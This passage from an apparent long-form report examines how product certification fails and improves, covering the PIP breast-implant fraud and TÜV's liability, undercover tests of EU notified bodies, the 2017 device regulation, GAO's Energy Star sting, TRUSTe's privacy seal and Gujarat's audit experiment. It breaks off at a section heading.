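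In the Paris case, TÜV also argued that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers' implants, and that the authorities saw a rise only at the end of 2009 (Cour de cassation, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*, 2023). It added that the law did not entitle it to receive the incident reports. The court did not need to decide whether the ruptures should have alerted TÜV, because the other evidence was enough. If TÜV's figures are right, waiting for injuries was a slow way to find the fraud, and the purchase records would have revealed it years earlier.

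The Paris court had also relied on serious and recurring faults that the auditors had recorded in how PIP sterilised implants and handled complaints. TÜV replied that PIP had corrected each fault and that none concerned the gel. I find these faults weaker evidence of the fraud than the missing purchases, but they do count against the certifier, because the auditors had played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate.

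Most of those auditors came from TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company that carried out the audits as a subcontractor. It had done business with PIP since 1997, and the judges found that the two had grown steadily closer. The French company also handled PIP's commercial dealings with the notified body, including setting the notified body's fee.

### How far liability should reach

Many of the women who sued lived outside Europe, in countries such as Colombia and Venezuela. TÜV argued that it owed them nothing, because the CE mark only lets goods circulate in the European market and other countries decide for themselves what to import. The Cour de cassation rejected this. The mark is meant to assure users that a device has passed strict checks, and people abroad trust it for the same reason. PIP's contracts with its exclusive distributors listed the mark as a feature of the product. After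 the French alert in 2010, health authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico issued warnings, suspended sales or advised distributors to stop selling the implants.

The court also approved €3,000 for the anxiety of not knowing whether an implant would fail, and another €3,000 for the moral harm of learning about the fraud. TÜV objected that some of these women had implants with the approved gel and would never suffer physical harm. That is true, but a certificate is supposed to remove uncertainty about which gel an implant contains.

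Patients had a practical reason to pursue the certifier, since PIP had no money and its insurer, Allianz, went to court to have its policies annulled. TÜV's lawyer complained in 2023 that PIP, which had committed the deception, was missing from the proceedings. The German appeal court's worry about indefinite liability is somewhat justified when a certificate covers so many products. If 400,000 women each received only the first €3,000, the total would be €1.2 billion. Certifiers facing that risk might charge much more or stop assessing implants.

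The French courts held TÜV liable because it failed to act on signs available to its auditors, not simply because a product it had certified was bad. A certifier can reduce its risk of liability by reading records more carefully or by asking for fewer of them. Asking for fewer is less attractive if the certifier has to make unannounced visits anyway, which the Commission began pressing notified bodies to do in 2012.

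## How good are the notified bodies? Undercover applications and official inspections

Few makers go as far as PIP did to deceive a notified body, so that case doesn't show how well the bodies handle an ordinary application for a bad device. Journalists have tried to find out by seeking approval for implants that should be rejected. After PIP, governments began inspecting the bodies in joint teams, and researchers have counted the safety alerts that follow approval.

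### A hip copied from a banned one

In 2012 the medical journal BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* jointly investigated notified bodies undercover. Experts wrote a technical file for a hip replacement that did not exist. They based it on a similar banned hip that was said to have caused problems in thousands of patients, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. The invented hip was metal-on-metal, with a metal ball moving in a metal socket. Surgeons put such hips into more than half a million people before makers recalled or withdrew them, according to *Medical Devices Harm Patients Worldwide As Governments Fail On Safety*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

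Reporters posing as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer then approached at least five of the roughly 70 notified bodies for medical devices. Published accounts name three and mention two more in Turkey, which is outside the EU but has bodies that grant the CE mark. The table combines Newcastle University's summary with Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*.

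| Body | What the reporters heard | How the body answered |
|---|---|---|
| EVPU, Slovakia | Provisional approval, and advice on having the hip count legally as British-made | Declined to comment |
| ITC, Czech Republic | Provisional approval, and similar advice | It had complied with the law |
| SGS, Budapest office | Advice on selling the Chinese hip as European, through a Hungarian company or a new one | Its technical review would have found the problems and the hip would not have got a CE mark |
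| Two Turkish bodies | They would loosen requirements to speed up approval | Not reported |

*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes one of the meetings, in Seoul, where four men from a firm called ITC in Asia presented themselves as the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. They had over 1,000 clients, charged a "competitive" fee, and could effectively guarantee the hip access to the European market. One of them said, "We only focus on how to help our clients."

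None of these bodies issued a certificate. SGS may be right that its reviewers would have rejected the hip. Salespeople often promise more than the technical staff will deliver, and the reporters did not take the application far enough to find out. It is harder to excuse the provisional approvals, or the body that, according to Newcastle University's summary, varied its fee depending on whether the device passed.

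The notified bodies' European association replied in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* that the system had proven to meet its objectives, though its implementation needed improvement. In October 2012 its members agreed to make their voluntary code of conduct compulsory. The code covers how a body organises itself, manages staff competence and carries out assessments.

### The mandarin net

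The better-known undercover application took place in 2014 and became famous in November 2018 through the Implant Files, the ICIJ's investigation of medical devices. Jet Schouten, a journalist on the Dutch consumer programme *Radar*, recalls in ICIJ's *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023) that the team cut up the net from a bag of mandarins and photographed it. They presented it as a vaginal mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs after a prolapse. Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, wrote the report on the mesh's advantages, according to the Wisbech Standard, a British local newspaper.

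*Radar* visited four bodies, BSI, Eurofins, Kiwa Meyer and TÜV Austria, and broadcast the hidden-camera footage on 1 and 8 December 2014. The Wisbech Standard reports that TÜV Austria's staff looked at the file and expected "no problem" with a CE mark. By the time the Implant Files appeared, the claim had become stronger. Lenzer (2018), in the BMJ, describes Schouten "convincing" notified bodies that the net was surgical mesh.

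TÜV Austria disputed the programme's version in *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar'* (2014), a letter to the editors. It said it had only looked through the paperwork and had raised 14 objections. The risk management file was missing, as was the document meant to show that the device met the legal requirements, including those on sterility and on whether the body tolerates the material. The clinical evaluation was too poor for a medical expert to start reviewing it. TÜV Austria had asked for a sample several times and never got one. The fictitious company, iSolve Medical, had not commissioned the full assessment, which would have taken at least 80 hours and included a factory visit. The broadcast showed the list of objections for about twenty seconds, but the narrator did not mention it.

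In a reply published by Radar, BSI pointed out that the programme had filmed a three-day training course for manufacturers in Britain, not the assessment of an application. SNITEM, the French medical technology association, added in 2018 that the net had only qualified for a review and would have failed within five minutes of the first audit (reported in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Polémique sur les DM*). SNITEM represents the manufacturers, but it is right that the net never had a CE mark.

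These replies answer most of what people later believed about the net, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened next. TÜV Austria's expert described the faults on camera as mostly formal, and a company can correct formal faults by writing better documents. *Radar* could have tested whether the body looked beyond the paper by supplying the missing risk file and a more polished clinical report, but it would also have had to invent a factory.

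The expert had also mentioned that only one of 250 product files had failed. TÜV Austria explained that a body lists the faults and the maker corrects them, and this repeats until the device passes or the maker gives up. A strict body and a lax one could therefore both report a pass rate of 99.6%, so the figure doesn't help tell them apart.

On 2 December 2014, before TÜV Austria's letter arrived, the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that the broadcast had clearly shown the system failing (Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*). An opposition member asked for an extra Dutch test of implants already approved elsewhere in Europe. Schippers doubted that EU rules would allow one, but she criticised a rule that the undercover application had relied on, which let a maker support an implant with a review of published studies instead of its own clinical study.

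Files for real mesh implants are more useful evidence than the undercover application for a net. In 2018 the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, examined the technical files of nine pelvic mesh implants then in use in the Netherlands and concluded that the files did not properly substantiate the implants' safety and performance. The law required a notified body to approve these implants, and notified bodies are paid to review such files. Some of the gaps were small, such as instructions that did not describe the operation well. RIVM's *Bekkenbodemmatjes. Marktverkenning en kwaliteit van technische documentatie* cautions that a gap in a file does not necessarily mean the product is faulty, and the manufacturers said they were improving the files.

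### Choosing one's own examiner

The undercover reporters did not pick bodies at random, so their results cannot show how many of the 70 were lenient. But a manufacturer with a bad device does not pick at random either. If five of the 70 would approve a particular bad hip, a maker who applied to one at random would have a 7% chance of reaching a lenient body. If it applied to a new body after each refusal, it would have a 55% chance of finding a lenient one within ten applications. A maker whose consultant knew which bodies were lenient would need only one. The bad hip would then carry the same CE mark as the good ones, even if the other 65 bodies were excellent.

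The main weakness of letting makers choose and pay their notified body is that a body that refuses a device can lose the customer to a more lenient one. Certificates from both are equally valid in every member state, so hospitals have no obvious reason to reward the stricter body. The European Commission acknowledged in 2014 that notified bodies differed in how deeply they examined devices, and that this could distort competition between them.

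BSI told *Radar* it had learned from clients who transferred from other notified bodies that "a few" of those bodies applied the requirements unevenly, and that it had lobbied the British regulator about this. BSI competes with those bodies and benefits from looking stricter, but its account fits the official one.

Some factors reduce the pressure to approve products. An established maker may want a demanding body because a recall costs far more than an assessment, and a well-known body has a reputation to protect. Payment also doesn't always depend on approval. TÜV Austria, for example, billed iSolve Medical for the first review even though the file was hopeless. It is easier to study how much payment influences auditors' findings where researchers can change who pays, as they did with factory auditors in Gujarat.

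### What the official inspections found

Until 2013 each government supervised its own notified bodies. A ministry might oversee only one or two (the Netherlands had a single body for medical devices, DEKRA) and know little about how other countries judged theirs.

The first step after PIP was to ask governments to reassess the bodies they had approved for high-risk devices. By the end of 2012 nearly all had done so. At least eight countries had ordered corrections or restricted what a body could assess, and one body had asked to give up its designation.

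Joint inspections followed, in which the home authority worked with experts from other countries and from the Commission, so a government could no longer be the only judge of a body on its own territory. The first round was voluntary and covered only about a third of the bodies. It consisted of 25 inspections in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014, according to the European Commission. An interim report found compliance "generally satisfactory" but identified faults in organisation and quality management (FDAnews' *EU is 'Raising the Bar' on Notified Bodies, Joint Audits Report Shows*). More seriously, a number of bodies could not show that the staff who assessed devices had suitable qualifications and experience, according to Clinica's *EU notified body joint assessments*.

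*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) then made the joint inspections compulsory, and they ran under it from December 2013 to January 2017. The Commission concluded in its public summary of this round that the inspections helped governments to interpret the rules in the same way and clarified what governments expected of a body. The summary leaves out how many bodies the teams inspected and how many failed.

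The best figure for removals comes from a letter to parliament by the Dutch health minister. *Hulpmiddelenbeleid in de gezondheidszorg* (2015) reports that ten notified bodies had lost their designation because of closer supervision since 2012. Two others had stopped assessing active implants, which are powered ones such as pacemakers. The count ends in February 2015, so it leaves out the last two years of the compulsory round. It also includes removals that resulted from other supervision, not only from the joint inspections.

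Ten out of about 70 is one body in seven. The average body can still be "generally satisfactory" when a few are very bad, but makers can seek out those few. Removing ten weak bodies may therefore have done more for patients than a modest improvement in the other sixty.

The inspection teams checked whether a notified body had qualified staff, sound procedures and a proper organisation, which is close to what a management-system certificate covers. A body could satisfy them and still approve a bad hip implant, so finding out whether approved devices are any good requires tracking how they perform in use.

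### Devices approved first in Europe and first in America

The United States is a natural comparison because a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to approve devices there. A 2016 cohort study in the BMJ by Hwang and colleagues followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that had received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the US (14%). After adjusting for differences such as the type of device and the size of the company, the researchers estimated that devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The true difference could therefore be modest or very large.

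The comparison has several weaknesses. The "first in the EU" group includes 103 devices that never received US approval, and these may be worse than the 129 that did. Companies also choose where to apply first, and those with thin evidence have good reason to start in Europe. The researchers found devices partly through press releases, so they probably missed obscure ones. An alert can mean anything from a change of wording to surgery for thousands of patients, and the study could not relate alerts to the number of patients with each device.

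Even a perfect comparison would reflect differences in the law as well as the quality of the notified bodies. European law at the time required less clinical evidence than the FDA did for its most demanding route, so a conscientious body that applied the European rules exactly would still have approved some devices that the FDA would have held back. The study is decent evidence that early European approval was riskier, but it doesn't show how much of the extra risk came from careless examiners.

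Early approval also has benefits. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 newly CE-marked devices for ten heart and blood vessel treatments. European approval came three to seven years before US approval, and only seven of the 27 devices were also approved in the US. Patients in Europe therefore got both good and bad devices years earlier. After the hip investigation, the independent French drug bulletin Prescrire focused on the bad devices, complaining in *European medical device regulation* that companies had sold several devices in Europe that the FDA had rejected.

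The American system is not a clean benchmark either. ICIJ reports that fewer than 5% of the devices the FDA reviews go through its full premarket approval. Most are allowed because they are "substantially equivalent" to something already on sale. Researchers traced 61 surgical meshes to two products approved in 1985 and 1996, and none of the 61 had completed clinical trials when the FDA approved it. A full approval can also be extended to later changes to a device. In 2004 the FDA allowed a thinner wire for a Medtronic heart defibrillator as a supplement to an approval more than ten years old, without tests in patients. About 268,000 people received the wire before Medtronic recalled it in 2007.

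Researchers know much less about European approvals because the notified bodies' files are secret. Wild and colleagues had no access to the evidence that the bodies had seen, so they used Austrian assessments made to decide whether insurers should pay. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review from 2012, reports that researchers wrote to makers about 192 devices that had been the subject of British safety alerts, asking for basic information such as the name of the approving body and the clinical data. Four makers supplied it. The review found only one direct comparison of European and American recalls, a consultancy report paid for by AdvaMed, the American device makers' association.

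Regulators have not always been better informed. According to a 2016 email between German and Danish health officials, which ICIJ obtained, EU regulators had no clinical data for about 90% of the highest-risk devices. The notified bodies had assessed these devices as sufficiently similar to existing products. In 2025, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* still found very little evidence on EU approvals because of a lack of public data.

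### What the 2017 regulation changed

The European Union replaced the old directives with *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which has applied since May 2021. Several of its provisions directly address the failures of the previous decade.

A notified body must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer that holds a quality-system approval at least once every five years and test samples of the devices during the visit. A fraud like PIP's could still go unnoticed for years between visits.

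The bodies had to apply for designation again, and joint inspection became a permanent part of the procedure. The regulation also makes it harder for makers to shop around, because they have to disclose whether another body has refused the same device or whether they withdrew an application before the decision. In the invented example above, the tenth body would now know about the nine refusals. It could still approve the hip, but it would have to explain why to its own authority if the hip failed.

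The rules on evidence changed as well. Makers of implants and other highest-risk devices must in principle run a clinical investigation. They can avoid one by showing that the device is equivalent to an existing product, but if that product belongs to a competitor, they need a contract giving them full access to its technical file, which competitors rarely grant. For the riskiest implants, a panel of independent experts also reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical data, but the panel's opinion is not binding.

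These rules would have made certification harder for the net, although it had not got far towards certification under the old ones. They should make more difference for devices like the nine Dutch meshes, whose files a notified body now has to read again.

### Fewer bodies and a long queue

Reassessing every body and every device at once required many more assessors, but the system had fewer. In 2012 about 70 bodies handled medical devices. In spring 2023, two years after the new rules took effect, only 39 had a designation under the regulation or its companion regulation for laboratory tests. The number had risen to 51 by June 2025, according to a survey of all the designated bodies in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026).

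In the 2018–2019 session, a Dutch member of parliament for the green party GroenLinks had already warned that the compulsory re-examination of implants was straining the notified bodies' capacity. The member asked the government to look into setting up a public notified body (Tweede Kamer). The party thought that no notified body should be commercial.

The survey shows how the work piled up under the main regulation.

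| | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 10,818 | 2,951 | 7,867 |
| June 2025 | 32,920 | 14,831 | 18,089 |

The difference is only a rough measure of the queue, because it includes refused and withdrawn applications and one application can produce several certificates. The bodies were working faster, since they had issued five times as many certificates in a little over two years, but applications were arriving even faster.

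The survey gives 817 refusals in one place and 1,115 in another, apparently because the higher count includes late figures from one body. Either way, notified bodies refused about 3 or 4 in every 100 applications, compared with the one in 250 that TÜV Austria's expert mentioned in 2014. A higher refusal rate is what one would expect from stricter bodies, but this is weak evidence, because the two rates measure different things and a body may refuse a device simply because it lies outside its field.

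To avoid shortages, the EU has repeatedly given makers more time to move to the new rules. Devices with older certificates can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Patients can't tell from the mark which rules an implant was approved under, because implants approved under the 2017 regulation and those still relying on older certificates both carry the letters CE and a four-digit number.

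### The case for loosening the rules

The law required the European Commission to evaluate the regulation by May 2027, but the Commission began in 2024 because of problems with the transition. Its *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) concentrates on whether devices are available, especially innovative ones and those for small groups of patients, and on costs for small companies.

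The evaluation concludes that the old system protected patients unevenly, and it lists insufficient clinical data, weak oversight of notified bodies and poor coordination between countries among the causes of unsafe devices. It also notes market signals of possible "systemic challenges" under the new rules, affecting availability, legal certainty and competitiveness. Covid made the transition harder by disrupting clinical studies and factory audits. Delays to EUDAMED, the European database of medical devices, which was supposed to end some of the secrecy, also made it harder.

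The Commission published the evaluation on 16 December 2025 together with a proposal to simplify the regulation and reduce its burden. The proposal would also have the European Medicines Agency support the expert panels, and it would change how the AI Act treats medical devices.

In 2018 ICIJ reported that patient advocates had fought for years to scrap the notified bodies, which they considered secretive and subject to serious conflicts of interest. Britain's Royal College of Surgeons asked for "drastic regulatory changes" and a register to track every implant, according to PMLive. Prescrire and its allies, including health insurers' associations, had called in 2012 for an overhaul centred on patient safety.

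Industry replied that the controls were already strict. MedTech Europe, the European association of device makers, stressed that controls had to preserve patients' access to devices as well as safety. AdvaMed argued that implants are much harder than drugs to test in randomised trials, and that compulsory trials would not eliminate future harm. SNITEM complained of sensationalism and reported that patients had cancelled operations after the Implant Files.

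Access is a serious argument, because a child with a rare heart defect may depend on a device that only one company makes, and the company may decide that a new certificate is not worth the cost. That is a reason to help with that device, but it does not support a return to bodies that examine less. For most implants, it is also difficult to know which checks patients could safely do without, because secrecy stopped researchers from checking the old approvals.

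The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, received the proposal on 17 December 2025. It can become law only if the Council and the European Parliament both agree.

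## Energy Star and TRUSTe: voluntary seals put to the test

An implant maker cannot sell in Europe without the CE mark, but most AI certificates are voluntary. Voluntary seals could have an advantage, because makers of bad products can legally sell without them and so may not apply. Two American seals, Energy Star for energy-efficient products and TRUSTe for websites, have had enough outside scrutiny to test whether bad makers do stay away.

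### The petrol-powered alarm clock

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the Energy Star label in 1992 to help buyers find energy-efficient computers, and the Department of Energy joined the programme in 1996. By 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models in about 60 categories. The agencies aimed to set each standard so that about a quarter of the models on sale would qualify. For most products, the maker got the label by reporting the efficiency figures itself.

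In June 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, began testing this procedure. Its staff invented four manufacturers, each with a website and a rented mailbox. Energy Star accepted all four as partners within two weeks without phoning or visiting any of them. The firms then submitted 20 products that did not exist. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), officials certified 15, rejected two, and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

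One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock. The form listed its model name as "Black Gold" and its size as that of a small generator, and described it as "surprisingly quiet". The energy figures were plausible, and EPA officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description. An air cleaner got the label in 11 days, although the picture on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. Officials queried a dehumidifier listed as 20% more efficient than its best rival, but accepted an email saying the figure was right.

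Real companies then found the invented firms on Energy Star's website and tried to buy from them. One wanted large, regular deliveries of a power adapter.

Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification, and both rejections came from that group. Officials rejected a light bulb because no accredited laboratory had tested it. They rejected a fan after asking the ventilation industry's testing institute, which had never seen it. Asking the certifier worked here, as it did with the pandemic masks. But officials did not ask the safety laboratory UL about the air cleaner, and took the maker's word that it met UL's standard.

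GAO's test shows that false claims could get past the paperwork, but not how many real manufacturers lied. Officials said that they relied on competitors to test each other's products, and on tests of goods already on sale. The EPA ran no tests of goods on sale before 2002 and covered only 244 models from then until 2009, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). The EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Label Needs to Assure Superior Energy Conservation Performance* (2010) found that the agency set aside $70,000 of an $18.2 million budget for these tests in the 2006 fiscal year. The EPA could not give the inspectors an example of competitors policing each other, although GAO knew of one, in which complaints from rivals led the Department of Energy to question how LG tested its refrigerators.

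### Testing before and after sale

The two agencies had agreed on stricter rules in September 2009, while GAO's investigation was under way. Since January 2011, a new product can carry the label only after an EPA-recognised laboratory has tested it and an independent certification body has approved it. Certifiers must also test 5% to 20% of models each year, depending on the category, and take them from shops or warehouses where possible. The EPA can nominate up to half of these models, and the certifier picks the rest at random. The maker pays for the tests but cannot choose the sample, and a model that fails loses the label.

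Some makers complained to GAO about the cost. Many partners objected that they could not appeal to an independent reviewer if the EPA disqualified a product, even though they needed the label to sell in many markets. A certifier also tests models it approved itself, for paying customers.

Later official tests found more failures than Energy Star's reputation would suggest. In a pilot launched in 2010, the U.S. Department of Energy (2012) tested one unit each of 239 labelled models, and tested more units if the first used at least 5% more energy or water than the standard allowed. On the first test, 44 models (18%) did badly enough to need further action, and the department eventually referred 24 (10%) to the EPA. Room air conditioners and freezers did worst, while all 19 water heaters passed. Because the pilot began before the new rules, most of these models had probably earned the label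 on their makers' own figures.

Compact fluorescent bulbs did much worse. *Overview of CFL Verification Testing Results Jan 2010-Apr 2014* (Jantz-Sell, 2014) reports that 147 of 424 models (35%) clearly failed at least one test. For some models, none of the sample bulbs lasted even 40% of the advertised life. Even the old rules had required an outside laboratory test for bulbs, which had kept GAO's invented bulb from getting the label. But such a test, like the type examination of a toy, does little to stop the factory from making worse bulbs later.

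EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) gives a compliance rate of 94% for the 1,218 models that certifiers tested in 2023. Compliance varied widely between categories, though shoppers saw the same star on a bulb as on a dishwasher. Lighting accounted for 132 of the models tested and 45 of the 74 disqualified that year, or about one disqualification for every three tests. All other categories together had 29 disqualifications for 1,086 tests, or under 3%. These rates are rough, because some models disqualified in 2023 had failed in an earlier year.

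A label can also lose value when every model really does meet its standard. In 2010 the EPA's inspectors complained that the programme had tried to qualify as many products as possible at the expense of picking out the most efficient. The EPA later estimated that more than 87% of standard-sized dishwashers would meet a standard due in 2011, so it replaced that standard with one that about 21% would meet. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) reports that the EPA has not worked on updating specifications since early 2025, when news broke of its plans to abolish the label. The Department of Energy is due to take over the programme by July 2027.

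### A privacy seal on the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold a seal to websites that met its privacy requirements, for up to $7,999 a year. eBay showed the seal on its registration page. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal.

Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, checked roughly half a million of the web's most popular sites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, against TRUSTe's published list of members. The trustworthiness ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs offered by the sites on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The table also includes BBBOnLine,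 a rival privacy seal linked to the Better Business Bureau.

| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Share not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal's likelihood ratio is about 0.45, the same as for the CE and UKCA marks on Which?'s 23 toys, but Edelman's figure rests on far more data. A cautious visitor should have taken the seal as a mild warning, although about 95% of sealed sites were trustworthy.

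The gap narrowed but remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with features such as downloads and sign-up forms. This comparison tested an innocent explanation for the gap, that such sites are more likely to want a seal and also have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The gap also persisted after adjusting for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

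TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that a third had appeared on its list through a database error. The objection about privacy has some force, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send. Maxmoolah.com, one of the four, generated 485 emails a week to a single test address. The seal might have been accurate about such a site's privacy policy, but few visitors would have understood it so narrowly.

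TRUSTe also rarely acted against its members. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and, by Edelman's count, none led it to require a member to change its practices or to revoke a seal.

TRUSTe's website said that it rechecked every member each year. In a complaint announced in November 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had 1,554 member sites in January 2006. If membership stayed near that level, the skipped checks were about a tenth of those due. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let members go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

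TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive said the company regretted not living up to "our own standards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). It paid $200,000, equal to 25 annual fees at the top rate, and accepted a ban on misrepresenting its checks. The FTC did not allege that the unchecked sites had mistreated their users, so the case is evidence only about TRUSTe's diligence.

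### Adverse selection, step by step

Edelman found what economists call adverse selection, where an offer attracts the people its provider least wants. Health insurance, for example, appeals most to people who expect to fall ill.

Suppose visitors can't tell honest websites from dishonest ones, and some of them trust a seal. An honest site with a good reputation gains little from buying one, because its customers already trust it. A site that makes money by tricking visitors into installing spyware may gain a lot, because the seal leads more of them to trust it. The fee is the same for both, so if the certifier barely checks, dishonest sites will buy the seal more often than honest ones, and its likelihood ratio will fall below 1.

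In a hypothetical market of 1,000 websites, 900 are honest and 100 are dishonest. The seal is worth its fee to 10% of the honest sites and 40% of the dishonest ones, so 90 honest and 40 dishonest sites apply. The certifier approves every honest applicant. The table shows what happens as it rejects more of the dishonest ones.

| Dishonest applicants refused | Honest sites with seal | Dishonest sites with seal | Share of sealed sites that are honest | Likelihood ratio |
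|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 40 | 69% | 0.25 |
| Half | 90 | 20 | 82% | 0.5 |
| Three quarters | 90 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Nine tenths | 90 | 4 | 96% | 2.5 |

A visitor who ignores seals has a 90% chance of landing on an honest site. The certifier's seal is misleading unless it refuses at least three quarters of dishonest applicants, and the seal helps visitors only if it refuses more than that. A certifier that refuses only half of them does more harm than having no seal, even though it might reasonably think it was doing a useful job.

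Like a notified body, the certifier also risks losing a fee each time it refuses an applicant. In theory, visitors should learn to ignore a bad seal, and sites should then stop buying it. Edelman suggests that this can take a long time if visitors learn slowly or some never learn, because later members benefit from the good reputation of the earliest ones. TRUSTe's history fits this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. But Edelman had no ratings from those earlier years and used current ones, so a site that became untrustworthy later counts as untrustworthy from the start.

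### Where voluntary seals have worked

The best evidence is that Energy Star was not the disaster before 2011 that this reasoning implies, even though an invented firm could get the label for a feather duster. *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), from the EPA's Office of Inspector General, reports tests of labelled and unlabelled products against the same standards. The inspectors bought two units each of 60 labelled models and 15 unlabelled ones, divided equally among DVD and audio products, computer monitors and printers, and had the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, test them.

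Of the 120 labelled units, 118 (98%) met the standard, compared with 18 of the 30 unlabelled ones (60%). The likelihood ratio depends on how common the label was. If a quarter of models had it, the ratio was about 26, far above any of the CE mark figures for toys and chargers. This ratio is imprecise, because the only two labelled units that failed were printers of the same model. If one more labelled model had failed, the ratio would have been about 13. The inspectors also bought from major retailers, where the kind of firm GAO invented would be rare.

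Several things probably protected the Energy Star label. Laboratories can measure a printer's power use consistently, so a rival could catch a false claim, as happened to LG. Large printer makers also had reputations to lose and little to gain by lying, since an inefficient printer can still sell without the label. A spyware company has no comparable honest business to fall back on. But the incentive to cheat grows as a seal becomes more successful. By 2010, some states were paying rebates on Energy Star appliances out of nearly $300 million in federal money, and federal agencies generally had to buy efficient models.

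The label was less useful for finding the best product. Two of the ten unlabelled DVD and audio units used less standby power than 38 of the 40 labelled ones. The inspectors concluded that the EPA could not be certain labelled products were the more efficient choice. When 60% of unlabelled products also meet the standard, the label helps buyers avoid the worst products, but buyers who avoid everything without it will reject many good ones.

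Where cheating is more profitable, the certifier has to make the seal harder for bad applicants to get. BBBOnLine reviewed applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own rules. By Edelman's figures, BBBOnLine's likelihood ratio was about 2.4, but with only three untrustworthy members, the difference from unsealed sites was not statistically significant. The reviews were slow and applications piled up. BBBOnLine had issued 631 privacy seals when Edelman counted, and it closed the programme to new applicants before his paper came out.

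## Auditors paid by those they audit: Gujarat's factories and New York's hiring software

TRUSTe and Europe's notified bodies took their fees from the companies they judged. Individual cases don't reveal how much the fees contributed to their failures, because a certifier may also be lazy, short of staff or deceived. A better test would change how some auditors are hired and paid, and compare them with auditors on the old terms. Four economists did this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in 2009 and 2010. New York City later required audits of hiring software but let each employer choose and pay the auditor.

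### How a factory bought its audit

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The High Court then ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. The audits supplemented inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

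The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to have qualified members and renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors for filing false reports. A plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

But each plant chose and paid its auditor. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits a year and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board believed that the reports were inaccurate and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to have the audits scrapped because the board did not act on them, and lost.

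### Four changes at once

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment they ran with the board on 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

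Plants in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit, whatever the report contained. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew their readings might be checked, but not when.

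In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, which they scored by how closely each auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

Towards the end of that year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants in the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. These repeat readings showed how accurate the ordinary audits had been. They did not affect anyone's pay and never went to the board.

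### Readings just under the limit

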